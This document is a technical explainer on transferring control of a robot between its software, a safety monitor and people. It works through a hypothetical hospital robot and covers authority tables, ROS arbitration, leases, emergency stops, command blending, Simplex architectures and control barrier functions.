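# Handing over control between a robot, its safety monitor and a human: actuator authority, takeover time and unanswered requests

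## Who can control a robot, and what happens when control changes hands

A handover transfers control of a robot from its own software to a person, from the person back to the software, or from either to a safety device. Robots that work mostly on their own need handovers because their software can cope with most situations but not all. Automated cars are the best-studied case. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, report wide agreement that current driving automation cannot handle every traffic situation a human driver can. Developers of driverless services therefore want a remote person to help over a wireless network when the automation cannot cope.

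A handover transfers control authority, which is the right to have a given actuator carry out one's commands. The system itself enforces this right. An actuator is a part that moves or holds something, such as a drive motor, a brake, an arm joint or a gripper. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) treats the hardware as a resource over which two agents, a human operator and an automatic control system, hold control rights. Many robots have more than two such agents.

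A hypothetical hospital robot, with invented specifications, carries blood samples from the wards to the laboratory. Its wheeled base travels at 1.2 m/s, a normal walking pace, and brakes at 1 m/s², so it needs 1.2 seconds and 0.72 m to stop. A parking brake locks the wheels at rest. An arm mounted on the base holds a tray of glass vials in its gripper. A safety monitor, a simpler and separately checked component, watches the robot and can block or replace commands. A remote assistant in a control room looks after this robot and several others, and any nurse in the corridor can reach the robot's stop button and small joystick.

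### The parties

| Party | What the party can see | How fast the party can act | What the party can command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous software | Camera images, laser scans, map, task plan | Many times a second | Base, arm, gripper, parking brake |
| Safety monitor | Speed, distance to the nearest object, age of the last command | Within hundredths of a second | Can stop the base, freeze the arm and set the parking brake; cannot open the gripper |
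| Nurse in the corridor | The whole scene directly, but not the robot's plan or internal faults | Within seconds of noticing | Stop button; base, through the joystick |
| Remote assistant | Delayed video, map, the robot's status report | Seconds to minutes, since other robots may be waiting | No actuator; gives answers and proposes paths |
| Remote driver (this hospital has none) | Delayed video and sensor displays | Seconds to take over, then continuously, behind a network delay | The actuators that the system grants |

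Speed largely determines whether the robot or a person should handle a problem. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of learning robots that act in the physical world, assigns fast hazards to automatic protection on the robot, because people react too slowly to many collisions, contacts and losses of balance. It gives people the ambiguous cases, the authorisations and the choice of how to recover, when there is time. The hospital robot travels 60 cm in half a second, so waiting for a nurse to look up will not protect somebody who steps out of a doorway right in front of it.

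A safety monitor needs authority over the robot's actions as well as speed. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) use the term "intervention authority" for the power to modify, reject or replace an action, and note that an alarm prevents nothing unless some component has that power. They also distinguish command filtering, which acts on one command at a time, from human takeover, which determines what happens once the robot cannot continue as planned.

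A safety monitor that brakes for a moment has not taken over the robot's job. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for automated cars, treats automatic emergency braking similarly, with the driver still performing the driving task because the system intervenes only momentarily.

### Answering, approving and driving

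People use the word "takeover" for different events. The hospital robot stops at a dark patch on the floor, sends the assistant a picture and asks whether the patch is a shadow or a puddle. Later it proposes to pass a parked bed on the left and waits for approval. Then a nurse grips the joystick and steers the robot into the lift. Control authority over an actuator changes hands only in the third event, when the nurse steers.

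Shi and colleagues distinguish a remote assistant from a remote driver by where the person's input goes in the vehicle's software. Driving software has a "sense" stage, which turns sensor data into a picture of the surroundings and predicts how other road users will move. A "plan" stage chooses an action, a path and a speed, and an "act" stage turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. If the software uses the input only while sensing or planning, the person is a remote assistant, and the vehicle may still check the input, replan around it or override it. If the input goes straight to the controllers or actuators, the person is a remote driver.

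SAE International's examples of remote assistance fit this scheme. In one, a driverless car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over, and a remote assistant sees on camera that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In another, the assistant draws a new path around unannounced roadworks and the car follows it.

A remote operator's equipment does not determine whether the operator is driving the car or assisting it. Shi and colleagues describe an operator who has a steering wheel and pedals and faces an object that the car cannot interpret. The operator steers as if to drive over it, but the car uses this input only as information that the object is harmless and does its own driving, so the operator is assisting. If a car instead draws a suggested path on the video and the operator follows it by hand, this is remote driving, because the operator produces the steering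 commands.

Other sources use different categories and definitions. The *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) lists remote monitoring, with very limited means of intervening, as a third category, whereas Shi and colleagues see monitoring as part of the other two. Under SAE International's definition, a remote driver can be close to the vehicle. Someone who stands beside a car and holds down a key-fob button while it parks itself counts as one, and so would the nurse with the joystick. For a robot in a building, it is more useful to define a remote driver narrowly, as a person elsewhere whose inputs directly command the actuators and who must therefore work through cameras and a network.

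The stage test works less well for newer robots than for cars because it relies on the software having separate stages. Gao and colleagues note that in a robot, one learned model may perform several of these functions. For such a robot, it seems better to ask whether the person's input is itself the motor command or only something the software takes into account when computing one.

An assistant can endanger a robot by giving a wrong answer, even without holding control authority. If the assistant says that a patch on the floor is a shadow when it is a puddle, a robot full of glass drives onto a wet floor. Shi and colleagues warn that an assistant who declares an area drivable may cause a car to disregard an object it had correctly detected. The car then operates outside its operational design domain (the conditions it was designed for), where its collision avoidance is no longer reliable.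 They conclude that the assistant must keep watching in such a case, but not when the car stays within its domain.

### One handover, step by step

Suppose the hospital robot detects a hose across the corridor, cannot classify it, and calls for a nurse to steer. The times below are also invented.

| Moment | Seconds after detection | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Limit detected | 0 | The software finds no path that it can trust |
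| Request sent | 0.5 | A tone and a light come on; the hose is 6.7 m away |
| Person notices | 3 | A nurse turns round |
| First input | 7.5 | She moves the joystick on purpose |
| Stable control | 12 | The base follows her intended path without jerks or corrections |
| Control returned | 60 | The hose is behind the robot, and the software drives again |

The signal at 0.5 seconds is the handover request. Car researchers call it a takeover request, and SAE International calls it a request to intervene. The takeover time runs from the request to the first deliberate control input, here 7 seconds. Accidentally brushing the joystick does not count. The handover itself lasts from the decision to ask until the receiver is in stable control. The nurse needs another 4.5 seconds after the first input to reach stable control, and a study that reports only takeover times would leave out those seconds.

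The time budget runs from the request to the moment when the robot can no longer continue safely without an answer. The base needs 0.72 m to stop, so it can roll on for about 6 m before it must brake. At 1.2 m/s that takes 5 seconds. If the designer expected a takeover time of 4 seconds, the remaining second is the takeover buffer. This buffer is too short for the nurse. The robot starts to brake by itself five seconds after the request and has been standing still for almost a second when she touches the joystick.

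That braking is the fallback, which is what the robot does by itself when it cannot continue and no person has taken control. The state it aims for, often a stop in a suitable place, is called the minimal risk condition. More generally, Gao and colleagues say that a human takeover needs a defined transition and a bounded delay, and that the robot needs a safe way to wait if the delay can exceed the remaining safety margin.

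During those seconds it must be clear who is in charge. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for a record of who or what controlled the robot, when that changed, on what information, and whether the recipient actually took control, because otherwise each side may expect the other to act. Arbiters and leases help with this. An arbiter is the component that decides whose command reaches an actuator. A lease is control authority that the system grants to one party at a time, and it lapses unless the holder renews it.

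A system also needs a rule for returning control to the robot. Gao and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, which calls in a human supervisor when a state looks novel or risky. It returns control only when the robot's proposed action agrees with the supervisor's and the estimated risk has fallen below a second threshold. ThriftyDAgger estimates the risk of task failure, not the risk of injury, so its rule would not by itself justify letting the hospital robot drive on.

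Chiou and colleagues distinguish human-initiative systems, in which only the operator may switch between joypad driving and autonomous navigation, from mixed-initiative systems, in which the software may also switch. In their simulated disaster-response trials, operators with mixed-initiative systems navigated better, did better on a demanding second task and reported less workload. The trial with a physical robot was less encouraging because the operator and software came into conflict over control. In their earlier work, operators switched modes when performance dropped or the context called for it, but also because they preferred one mode, which suggests that a logged takeover does not necessarily mean the operator spotted a fault.

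### The SAE levels behind the driver studies

Most measurements of handovers come from studies of people in cars. These studies label the cars by SAE level, which describes the roles the design assigns to the human and the system. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises throughout and responds to whatever the system misses. At level 3, the car does all the driving within its operational design domain, but needs a "fallback-ready user", a qualified person who can take over on request. At level 4, the car also performs the fallback and reaches a minimal risk condition without help.

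Only level 3 depends on the user responding to a request to intervene. The user does not have to watch the road but must be receptive, which SAE International compares to noticing a ringing telephone that one was not monitoring. After the request, the car keeps driving for "at least several seconds", and the user is supposed to take over. Some level 3 cars can pull onto an empty shoulder by themselves, but the level does not guarantee that they can do so whenever necessary. If the user never responds, the remaining option is a "failure mitigation strategy", such as stopping in the lane. A level 4 car may also invite a passenger to drive, but it does not depend on the passenger's reply.

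Although the levels apply only to road vehicles, the hospital robot has to be designed like a level 4 vehicle in one respect. It may request help, but its design cannot depend on anyone responding, because the robot has nobody on board, its assistant may be busy with another robot, and the corridor may be empty at night.

### Why the base can stop and the gripper must not open

SAE International defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" of the vehicle. This is usually enough for the hospital robot's base. On a clear, level floor, it can brake to a stop and stand with the parking brake on until somebody comes. The base has to stop before the parking brake closes, because closing it at 1.2 m/s would lock the wheels and jolt the tray.

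The arm is a harder case. Freezing it is fine when the tray is tucked in over the base, but a slow retreat would be better when the arm is reaching across a bed with a patient in it.

Cutting power to the gripper can cause damage. Gao and colleagues summarise the three kinds of stop in the machinery standard IEC 60204-1: category 0 removes power immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power, and category 2 stops it with the power still on. Emergency stops generally have to be category 0 or 1, except where keeping the power on prevents further hazards. Gao and colleagues add that removing power may release a load. If the gripper's fingers need current to squeeze, a category 0 stop of the whole robot drops the vials, and a category 1 stop drops them a moment later. The designer must either choose a gripper that stays closed without power or give it a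 supply that the stop button doesn't cut.

The gripper should hold on by default, but it also needs a deliberate, supported way to let go, since its fingers might have closed on somebody's hand. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes the general point that stopping at once can be unsafe for a robot holding a hazardous object, and names safe unloading and transfer to a person among the alternatives.

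The same difference affects the handover to the nurse. Her joystick moves only the base. If one switch gave her control authority over the whole robot, she would steer the wheels while no one commanded the gripper. The software therefore has to keep controlling the gripper, which holds the tray, while she drives.

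## Deciding who may command each actuator

Because several parties can hold control authority over one robot at the same time, a designer has to assign it actuator by actuator. An authority table does this with one row per actuator and one column per party. Each cell contains one of four entries:

- "May command": the actuator carries out the party's commands.
- "May only stop": the party can halt the actuator but cannot start it again.
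- "May only propose": the party can suggest a movement, and whoever commands the actuator decides whether to make it.
- "None": the system discards anything the party sends.

### The hospital robot's table

During normal operation, the software drives, the nurse can only press the stop button, and the remote assistant proposes paths. A party that "may only stop" can set the parking brake but not release it.

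| Actuator | Software | Safety monitor | Nurse | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive motors | May command | May only stop | May only stop | May only propose |
| Parking brake | May command | May only stop | May only stop | None |
| Arm joints | May command | May only stop | May only stop | None |
| Gripper | May command | None | None | None |

Neither the monitor nor the stop button acts on the gripper, because it must keep holding the vials no matter what else stops. A different table applies once the nurse has taken the joystick.

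| Actuator | Software | Safety monitor | Nurse | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive motors | None | May only stop | May command | None |
| Parking brake | None | May only stop | May command | None |
| Arm joints | May only stop | May only stop | May only stop | None |
| Gripper | May command | None | None | None |

The nurse takes command of the parking brake together with the drive motors because both act on the same wheels. If the software kept control of the brake, it could lock the wheels while she was steering. She doesn't need a separate brake lever because the joystick's electronics release the brake when she grips the handle and set it again once the wheels have stopped. Nobody may move the arm during the handover. It stays tucked in over the base so that she can judge the robot's width by sight.

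A designer can check such a table by row and by column. A row should never contain two "may command" entries, and a row with none is acceptable only if the actuator can safely hold still. To check a column, the designer supposes that its party has failed and looks for actuators that nobody else can operate. In both tables only the software can open the gripper, so if the software crashed with the fingers closed on a patient's hand, no one could free the hand. The robot therefore needs a release lever that a nurse can pull with one hand while supporting the tray with the other. The lever should uncouple the fingers from their motor, because otherwise the nurse and the motor would pull against each other.

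The tables do not specify when the monitor should use its power to stop, or what message order ensures that the software's authority over the wheels ends before the nurse's begins, so the designer must decide both.

### Exclusive claims

An authority table has no effect until something in the robot enforces it. Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source toolkit in which separate programs exchange messages over named channels called topics. By default, any program can publish velocity commands on the topic that drives the wheels. In *Mechanism to prevent multiple publishers simultaneously publishing contradictory messages to a topic?*, a developer who posts as grouchy (2020) asked for a lock that one program could hold while the others waited, but suspected that this went against the principles of this kind of messaging.

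The ros2_control framework provides such a lock closer to the hardware, as described in its *Example 7*. Each hardware driver offers command interfaces, such as the velocity of the left wheel, and read-only state interfaces for sensor readings. A controller, the software that computes motor commands, lists the interfaces it needs, and the framework checks that all of them are available before starting it. No other controller can then use those command interfaces until the first one releases them. If two controllers need the same command interface, the framework's controller manager reports an error, as ICube Robotics explains.

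While the robot runs, the controller manager repeatedly reads the sensors, lets each active controller compute its commands, and writes those commands to the hardware. The default rate in ros2_control's *Controller Manager* is 100 cycles a second. An engineer can hand over control with a single command that deactivates one controller and activates another. ROS-Industrial's *Robots with Multiple Interfaces* demonstrates this command and the ones for checking the resulting claims. On the hospital robot, the navigation controller would release the wheels and the joystick controller would claim them, while the gripper controller kept its claim.

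Exclusive claims prevent two controllers from commanding the same actuator, but they don't prevent two programs from sending contradictory targets to the same controller. A controller normally reads its target from a ROS topic, and both programs can publish to that topic.

A controller's claim on an interface also does not expire. If the controller reports an error during a cycle, the manager deactivates it and tries to start any fallback controllers the engineer has listed. These start only if the interfaces they need are free at that moment, so the ros2_control documentation recommends testing the fallback in simulation first. If targets stop arriving, however, the controller may not report an error, and it can keep driving the wheels at the old speed unless its programmer made it check the age of the last target.

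### Priorities and timeouts

The ROS package twist_mux sits upstream of the controller, takes in velocity commands from several competing programs and passes on one stream. According to the ROS Wiki, each input has a priority from 0 to 255 and a timeout. twist_mux forwards a message only if it comes from the highest-priority input that has not timed out and is not blocked by a lock. The message is forwarded unchanged, with a delay of less than a millisecond. The wiki's example configuration gives navigation a priority of 10, a keyboard 90, and a joystick and a tablet 100 each, although the wiki advises against equal priorities. All four inputs have timeouts of half a second.

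With these settings, the nurse takes over as soon as her joystick sends a message. If she then lets go and the joystick stops sending, twist_mux keeps blocking navigation commands for half a second, until the joystick times out, and forwards nothing in the meantime. If the wheel controller has no timeout of its own, the base can roll another 60 cm on her last command. The next navigation message after the timeout goes through, and the software is driving again even though nobody decided to return control. The nurse may have let go only to move a chair out of the way.

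A lock in twist_mux prevents this by blocking inputs of lower priority when a separate on-off signal is set. The wiki's example includes a lock that reserves the wheels for the joystick. If the hospital robot sets this lock when the nurse takes the joystick, navigation stays blocked until somebody deliberately releases the lock. A lock can also have a timeout, so that it engages automatically if the program publishing its signal stops. The example sets that timeout to zero, which disables this automatic locking.

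The opposite problem arises with a joystick that continuously sends "zero speed" while nobody touches it. Its messages never time out, so navigation can never drive the robot. STRANDS's *Scitos cmd vel mux*, written for a research robot, solves this by giving the joystick priority only while the operator holds down a button, called a dead-man switch. Remote driving through a web browser has the next highest priority, followed by navigation and then a default input for programs written without arbitration in mind.

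Such a program could still publish straight to the output topic and bypass the priorities. The controller in ROS Index's *twist_mux_controller* combines both kinds of protection. It ranks manual commands first, autonomous ones second and unknown ones last, with timeouts of 0.2 seconds. It then sends the winning command through ros2_control's command interfaces, which it claims exclusively so that other controllers can't use them.

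### Leases

Under a priority scheme, a program that loses control receives no notice of it. With a lease, the program finds out at its next command. Spot, a four-legged robot that can carry an arm, works this way. In Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service*, a program that wants to command Spot goes through four steps:

1. It acquires a lease, which the robot grants only if the lease has no active owner.
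2. It keeps sending signals to retain the lease. If they stop for long enough, the robot marks the lease "stale" and another program may acquire it.
3. It attaches the lease to each command. The robot checks that the lease covers the right parts and is the newest one it knows of. If not, it rejects the command and reports the current owner.
4. It returns the lease when it has finished, which saves the next program from waiting for the timeout.

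Each lease carries a list of numbers. The first number goes up with every new lease, and an owner who delegates control to another program adds a number at the end. The robot compares the lists from the left, so [6, 1] takes priority over [5, 13]. If a tablet holds lease [5] and a navigation program then obtains [6], the robot rejects the tablet's next command, even if the tablet's user doesn't know about the change.

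A lease can cover the whole body or only the legs, the arm or the gripper, much like the rows of an authority table. Boston Dynamics advises most programs to send the lease for the whole body and let the robot determine which parts each command needs. This is convenient when one program does everything, but in a handover like the nurse's, whoever takes the body lease also takes the gripper, so the designer has to split the lease.

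A program can also take a lease by force from an active owner. Boston Dynamics reserves this for a human who knows what they are taking control from. In the third-party software that DroneDeploy documents, the "acquire" service takes the lease by force if another program owns it. An engineer used to Boston Dynamics' "acquire" would expect the request to be refused.

### Heartbeats and the emergency stop

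Spot's leases determine who may command the robot, while a separate service, Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, controls whether the motors may have power. An engineer lists the outside devices that must stay in touch with the robot and sets a time limit for each. The devices then send heartbeats, regular messages showing that the sender is still running and the link works. Each reply from the robot contains a number, which the device must send back with every binary digit flipped, so that 1011 becomes 0100. A wrong answer does not reset the timer, so a frozen program that only repeated its last message would fail to keep the motors on.

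A device can also use its heartbeat to request a stop. One setting cuts motor power immediately. The other makes Spot halt and sit down before cutting power, much like a category 1 stop in machinery. In release 3.2 and earlier, the motors could not start without this service. Since release 3.3 Spot can run without it, so a buyer has to check whether an installation uses it.

The time limit matters as much as the mechanism. The service accepts limits of up to 65,530 seconds (more than 18 hours) for one special device, whose messages Spot's firmware verifies. After the link breaks, the hospital robot travels a distance equal to its speed times the time limit, plus a braking distance of 0.72 m. A limit of 2 seconds allows 3.1 m of travel. Stopping within 1.5 m requires a limit of 0.65 seconds or less, but short gaps in the Wi-Fi will then halt the robot.

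A heartbeat from a tablet shows that the tablet is working, but its user may be away. A dead-man switch gives better evidence, but it shows only that a hand is on the device. The heartbeat and the commands may also fail together. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that backup components may depend on the same communication or power supply as the parts they back up. If an emergency stop message travels over the same Wi-Fi as the commands, a broken link blocks it, and the robot stops only when the heartbeat times out.

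In Husarion's design for a wheeled robot, losing communication with the emergency unit immediately stops the motor drivers and latches the emergency stop, so the robot can't move until someone resets it. An engineer can turn latching off with a switch. Without latching, the robot could start moving again on its own when the signal returned, perhaps while someone was inspecting it.

### The single point of control

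Factories have long faced a similar problem. A technician may be standing next to a robot arm and moving it with a handheld control unit when a colleague at the main panel, who cannot see the technician, presses "start". Under a single point of control, only one control station can move the robot at a time, so pressing "start" at the main panel has no effect.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the first part of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218, lists the single point of control among the robot's safety functions, alongside the start interlock and speed monitoring. The standard sets requirements for how safety functions perform and detect faults. A priority scheme in an ordinary ROS program may do the same job when the program runs correctly, but its designer would still have to show what happens when the program fails. The second part of the standard, which covers complete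 installations, gained a section on local control, remote control and the single point of control, according to IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026). ANSI describes a related requirement for a mode selector that an operator can lock, for example with a key, and that allows only one control or operating mode in each position.

None of this binds the maker of the hospital robot. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) summarizes the standard's scope, which excludes healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public. The principle is still useful in a hospital corridor, as long as it applies only to commands that move the robot, because anyone nearby should be able to stop it, whoever is driving.

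### Switching and blending

Claims, priorities and leases are all ways of switching, in which one party at a time commands an actuator. Blending instead combines the commands of two parties into one. Chiou and colleagues reserve the term "shared control" for systems that blend inputs and note that the human operator usually has no say in how the blending works.

With switching, the nurse has to know whether she is in control, and she gets the whole steering task at once when she takes over. Blending avoids that sudden change, but she has to learn how the robot responds when it only partly follows her commands. If she pushes the joystick left and the base goes straight, she cannot tell whether the joystick is broken or the software is steering right, and she will probably push harder. Blending also makes it difficult to establish whose command caused a collision.

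A simple blend is a weighted average. If h is the nurse's steering angle, r the software's and w her weight, between 0 and 1, then the robot steers at

w × h + (1 − w) × r.

Suppose a drip stand is 3 m ahead of the robot. The nurse steers 20 degrees to the left and the software steers 20 degrees to the right. On a straight path, either command would take the centre of the base about 1 m clear of the centre of the stand. If the robot averages the two commands with equal weights, the result is zero degrees and it drives into the stand.

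Giving the nurse more weight may not prevent a collision. If the robot's base and the foot of the stand are both round and 60 cm across, their centres must stay at least 60 cm apart, so the robot must steer at least about 11.5 degrees to one side. With a weight of 0.7 for the nurse, it steers only 8 degrees to the left and still hits the stand. Any weight between about 0.21 and 0.79 leads to a collision. The safe angles lie on either side of the stand, and an average of two safe angles can fall between them.

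Averaging two speed commands can also fail, even when either command would work alone. Suppose a trolley will block a crossing 2.4 m ahead of the robot from 3.5 to 5.5 seconds from now. The software commands 1.2 m/s to get the robot across first, while the nurse commands a stop to let the trolley pass. At the average speed of 0.6 m/s, the robot would reach the crossing after 4 seconds, when the trolley is in the way.

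Blending is safer when the parties agree on the plan and differ only in the details. For example, the system can first use switching to settle which side of the drip stand to pass. If the choice is left, it can then average two leftward paths, provided the paths in between are also clear. The system can also follow the person's commands and intervene only to prevent a collision. Chiou and colleagues call this safeguard teleoperation and count it as another form of shared control.

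Whatever the blending method, the safety monitor has to check the blended command. In each example, it would have approved both the nurse's command and the software's if it had checked them separately. The blending software also has to distinguish a missing input from a zero. If the joystick's link fails and the software treats the missing signal as "straight ahead", half the weight in the steering blend will go to a command nobody gave.

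### Authority split across actuators

Even with pure switching, different parties can command different actuators, as when the nurse steers and the software holds the tray. Cars with level 2 assistance can divide control in the same way. In some of these cars, pressing the brake cancels the speed control but leaves the steering assistance on. In some, the speed control stays on when the driver cancels the steering assistance by turning the wheel firmly.

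The result can be mode confusion, in which a person acts on a wrong belief about what the system is doing. For example, a driver brakes for a slower car, assumes that all the assistance is off, and is surprised when the wheel resists a lane change. It is worse when a driver swerves around a pothole and then relaxes, wrongly believing that the steering assistance has resumed. Nobody is steering, but the car still holds its speed, which seems to confirm the driver's belief.

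Cancelling all automatic control at the first touch would remove this ambiguity, but a driver who only wanted to avoid a pothole would suddenly have to manage the speed as well, and a car that stops accelerating without warning may surprise the driver behind. For actuators that jointly determine where the vehicle goes, full cancellation still seems worthwhile in most cases, because steering and speed are hard to judge separately.

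The split between the nurse and the robot is easier to justify because the gripper can hold the tray wherever the wheels are going. The nurse needs to know about the split, so a small display on the joystick could read "You are steering. The robot is holding the tray." It should change as soon as either part does. The display has to take its information from the arbiter, which controls whose commands reach the wheels. If it relied on the navigation program's record of who is steering, it would be wrong in the cases where a warning matters.

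### How failures of authority show

A robot shudders when two programs send conflicting commands to the same motor. Suppose navigation sends "forward at 1 m/s" twenty times a second while a forgotten test program sends "stand still" at the same rate. The motors cannot follow every change, so the base may creep forward at roughly half speed. This accidentally blends the two commands, which is as dangerous as blending them deliberately. In the log, the wheel command jumps between two values, and there are twice as many messages as either program sends. An exclusive claim on the wheels, with a single arbiter in front of it to choose which commands get through, fixes the problem.

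A replayed command looks like movement that nobody asked for, typically just after a connection recovers. Suppose the nurse sends a "forward" message when it is safe to do so, but the network delays it by four seconds. By the time it reaches the robot, she is standing in front of it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that nobody can judge a command without knowing the robot's current state, because the same command can have different consequences in different states.

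Timeouts that run from a message's arrival, as twist_mux's do, cannot catch this failure because a late message looks new. The basic ROS velocity message has no time stamp that would reveal the delay. Spot's sequence numbers show when a command arrives after a newer one, but not when the latest command is itself late. To detect a late command, the robot needs the time it was sent and a clock synchronised with the sender's. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* lists time synchronisation among the steps a program must take before operating Spot. A designer can then have the robot reject any command older than, say, 0.2 seconds.

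When a lease holder crashes, the robot may stand still and reject everyone's commands, with error messages that still list the crashed program as the owner. It accepts commands again once the lease goes stale and someone else acquires it. A stale lease does not by itself stop a robot that was moving when its owner crashed. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* lets a program arrange a stop in advance by listing actions for the robot to take after set periods of silence, such as a controlled stop and then motors off.

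These arrangements have a gap at the handover. If a program has tied its list of actions to its lease, the robot deletes the list as soon as it issues the next lease, and the new owner has to set up its own. The service also lets a program delete the automatic rule that marks its lease as stale. If such a program crashed, others would probably have to take the lease by force. A program that freezes temporarily poses a different hazard. If nobody has acquired its stale lease, the lease becomes valid again when the program resumes, and the program may carry on with a plan made for a corridor that has since filled with people.

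Two components can also both register as in control. This can happen when the arbiter restarts and grants the wheels to the joystick, but navigation misses the message. Both status displays then read "in control", and the log fills with rejected commands from navigation. If the robot is not following the planned path, navigation may keep increasing its correction, and the base will then lurch when navigation gets the wheels back. A

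 program should reset its calculations whenever it gains control.

The robot can tolerate a party's false belief that it is in control if the check takes place next to the motors. Spot rejects a command with an outdated lease whatever the sender believes, and it accepts only leases from the current "epoch", a label that prevents it from comparing lease numbers issued in different periods. The check doesn't help when each party believes the other is in control. In that case no commands arrive, so no rejections appear in the log, and the only sign of the problem is that nobody is driving the robot.

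## When a safety monitor may overrule the robot or the person

The hospital robot's safety monitor may stop the base no matter who is driving it. The robot hits somebody if the monitor acts too late, but the staff will look for a way to switch the monitor off if it acts too readily. The designer has to decide when the monitor intervenes, whether it may overrule the nurse as well as the software, and how either of them gets control back.

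### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers often cannot prove that a complex controller is safe, but they may be able to prove it for a much simpler one. The Simplex architecture uses both. The complex controller normally drives, and a decision module switches to the simple one while the simple one can still keep the system safe. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls this "using simplicity to control complexity". The decision module predicts the state that a command would lead to, and rejects the command if the system might become unstable there. It doesn't have to establish that the command is correct, which may be impossible.

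Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one could handle. In the hospital robot, the navigation software is the complex controller, and the simple controller brakes until the wheels stop and then sets the parking brake.

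The monitor has to switch to the simple controller before anything has visibly gone wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall, that has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. The simple controller also needs a safe state to end in. A ground robot can usually stand still, while a fixed-wing aircraft might circle in clear airspace.

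Runtime assurance applies the same idea to certification. The designer adds components that catch a function's misbehaviour as it happens, instead of proving before the first flight that the function will never misbehave. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (F3269, 2021) sets out such a system for drones. An input manager checks sensor data for consistency, and a safety monitor watches for behaviour outside set limits. A switch passes on the output of either the complex function or a recovery function. The 2017 edition described the monitor's threshold as a "soft limit", which leaves enough time for sensing, deciding and manoeuvring before the aircraft reaches the hard limit.

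*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind the revision. The protective components need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed on its own, so a monitor with less assurance cannot make up for unproven software. Wherever the complex function operates, the system must have a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, the designer has to develop it or forbid operation under those conditions.

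### How early the monitor must brake

The hospital robot brakes at 1 m/s² on a clean, dry floor, but the monitor should not count on one. Suppose the designer assumes 0.8 m/s², and a delay of 0.2 seconds between the moment an obstacle comes within range and the moment the brakes take hold. At speed v, with delay t and braking a, the robot needs a distance of

v × t + v² / (2a).

At 1.2 m/s, the stopping distance is 1.2 × 0.2 + 1.2² / (2 × 0.8) = 0.24 + 0.90 = 1.14 m. The monitor must act before the free distance ahead falls below that.

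The 1.14 m threshold applies to a stationary obstacle on a level floor. The robot takes 1.7 seconds to stop, and a person walking towards it at 1.2 m/s covers 2.04 m in that time, so the monitor would have to act at 3.18 m. If somebody steps out of a doorway half a metre ahead, no threshold helps, and the robot can avoid a collision only if it was already travelling at less than about 0.75 m/s. On a 1-in-20 downhill ramp, gravity cancels about 0.49 m/s² of the braking, and the stopping distance grows to 2.56 m. A fixed threshold of 1.14 m would not protect anyone at the bottom of the ramp, so the robot has to go down more slowly or take another route.

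A monitor that checks at intervals needs still more distance. If it checks ten times a second and finds 1.15 m free, the robot will be 12 cm closer at the next check. Engineers often cover this gap with a hand-tuned margin. In *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, Borquez (2026) instead calculates every state from which the system could cross the original boundary before the next check, assuming that the main controller does the worst thing possible. The monitor acts as soon as the system enters one of those states. In a simulation with updates every 0.2 seconds, a robot with the original boundary hit an obstacle, while one with the expanded boundary avoided it. The simulation assumed perfect knowledge of the robot's position and movement, so a real robot needs a further margin for measurement errors.

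If the 0.2-second delay does not already include the wait for the next check, the hospital robot's threshold rises from 1.14 to 1.26 m, which is enough if the speed stays constant. If faulty software could accelerate the robot at 1 m/s² between two checks, the robot would reach 1.3 m/s and the threshold would have to be 1.44 m. A speed limiter in the motor electronics that the software cannot override would keep the threshold at 1.26 m.

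### Changing a command instead of replacing it

A Simplex switch replaces the complex controller's command entirely. A safety filter changes it only as much as safety requires, often with the help of a control barrier function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start from a function h(x) that measures the safety margin in state x. It is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter allows a command only if

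dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin would change under that command. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and increases with it. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero. The filter picks the command closest to the original among those that meet this condition.

For the hospital robot, let h be the free distance that will remain after the 0.2-second delay, minus the braking distance v²/(2a). If α simply multiplies h by 1 per second, the condition becomes a limit on acceleration:

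acceleration ≤ a × (h/v − 1).

At 1.2 m/s, the filter then sets these limits:

| Free distance now | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.24 m | 2.1 m | 0.6 m/s² |
| 2.34 m | 1.2 m | 0 (the robot may keep its speed) |
| 1.74 m | 0.6 m | −0.4 m/s² (half braking) |
| 1.14 m | 0 | −0.8 m/s² (full braking) |

The filter starts slowing the robot 1.2 m earlier than the switch would, but does so gently, which suits a tray of glass vials. If α multiplied h by 2 instead, the robot could keep its speed until 1.74 m and would then brake harder.

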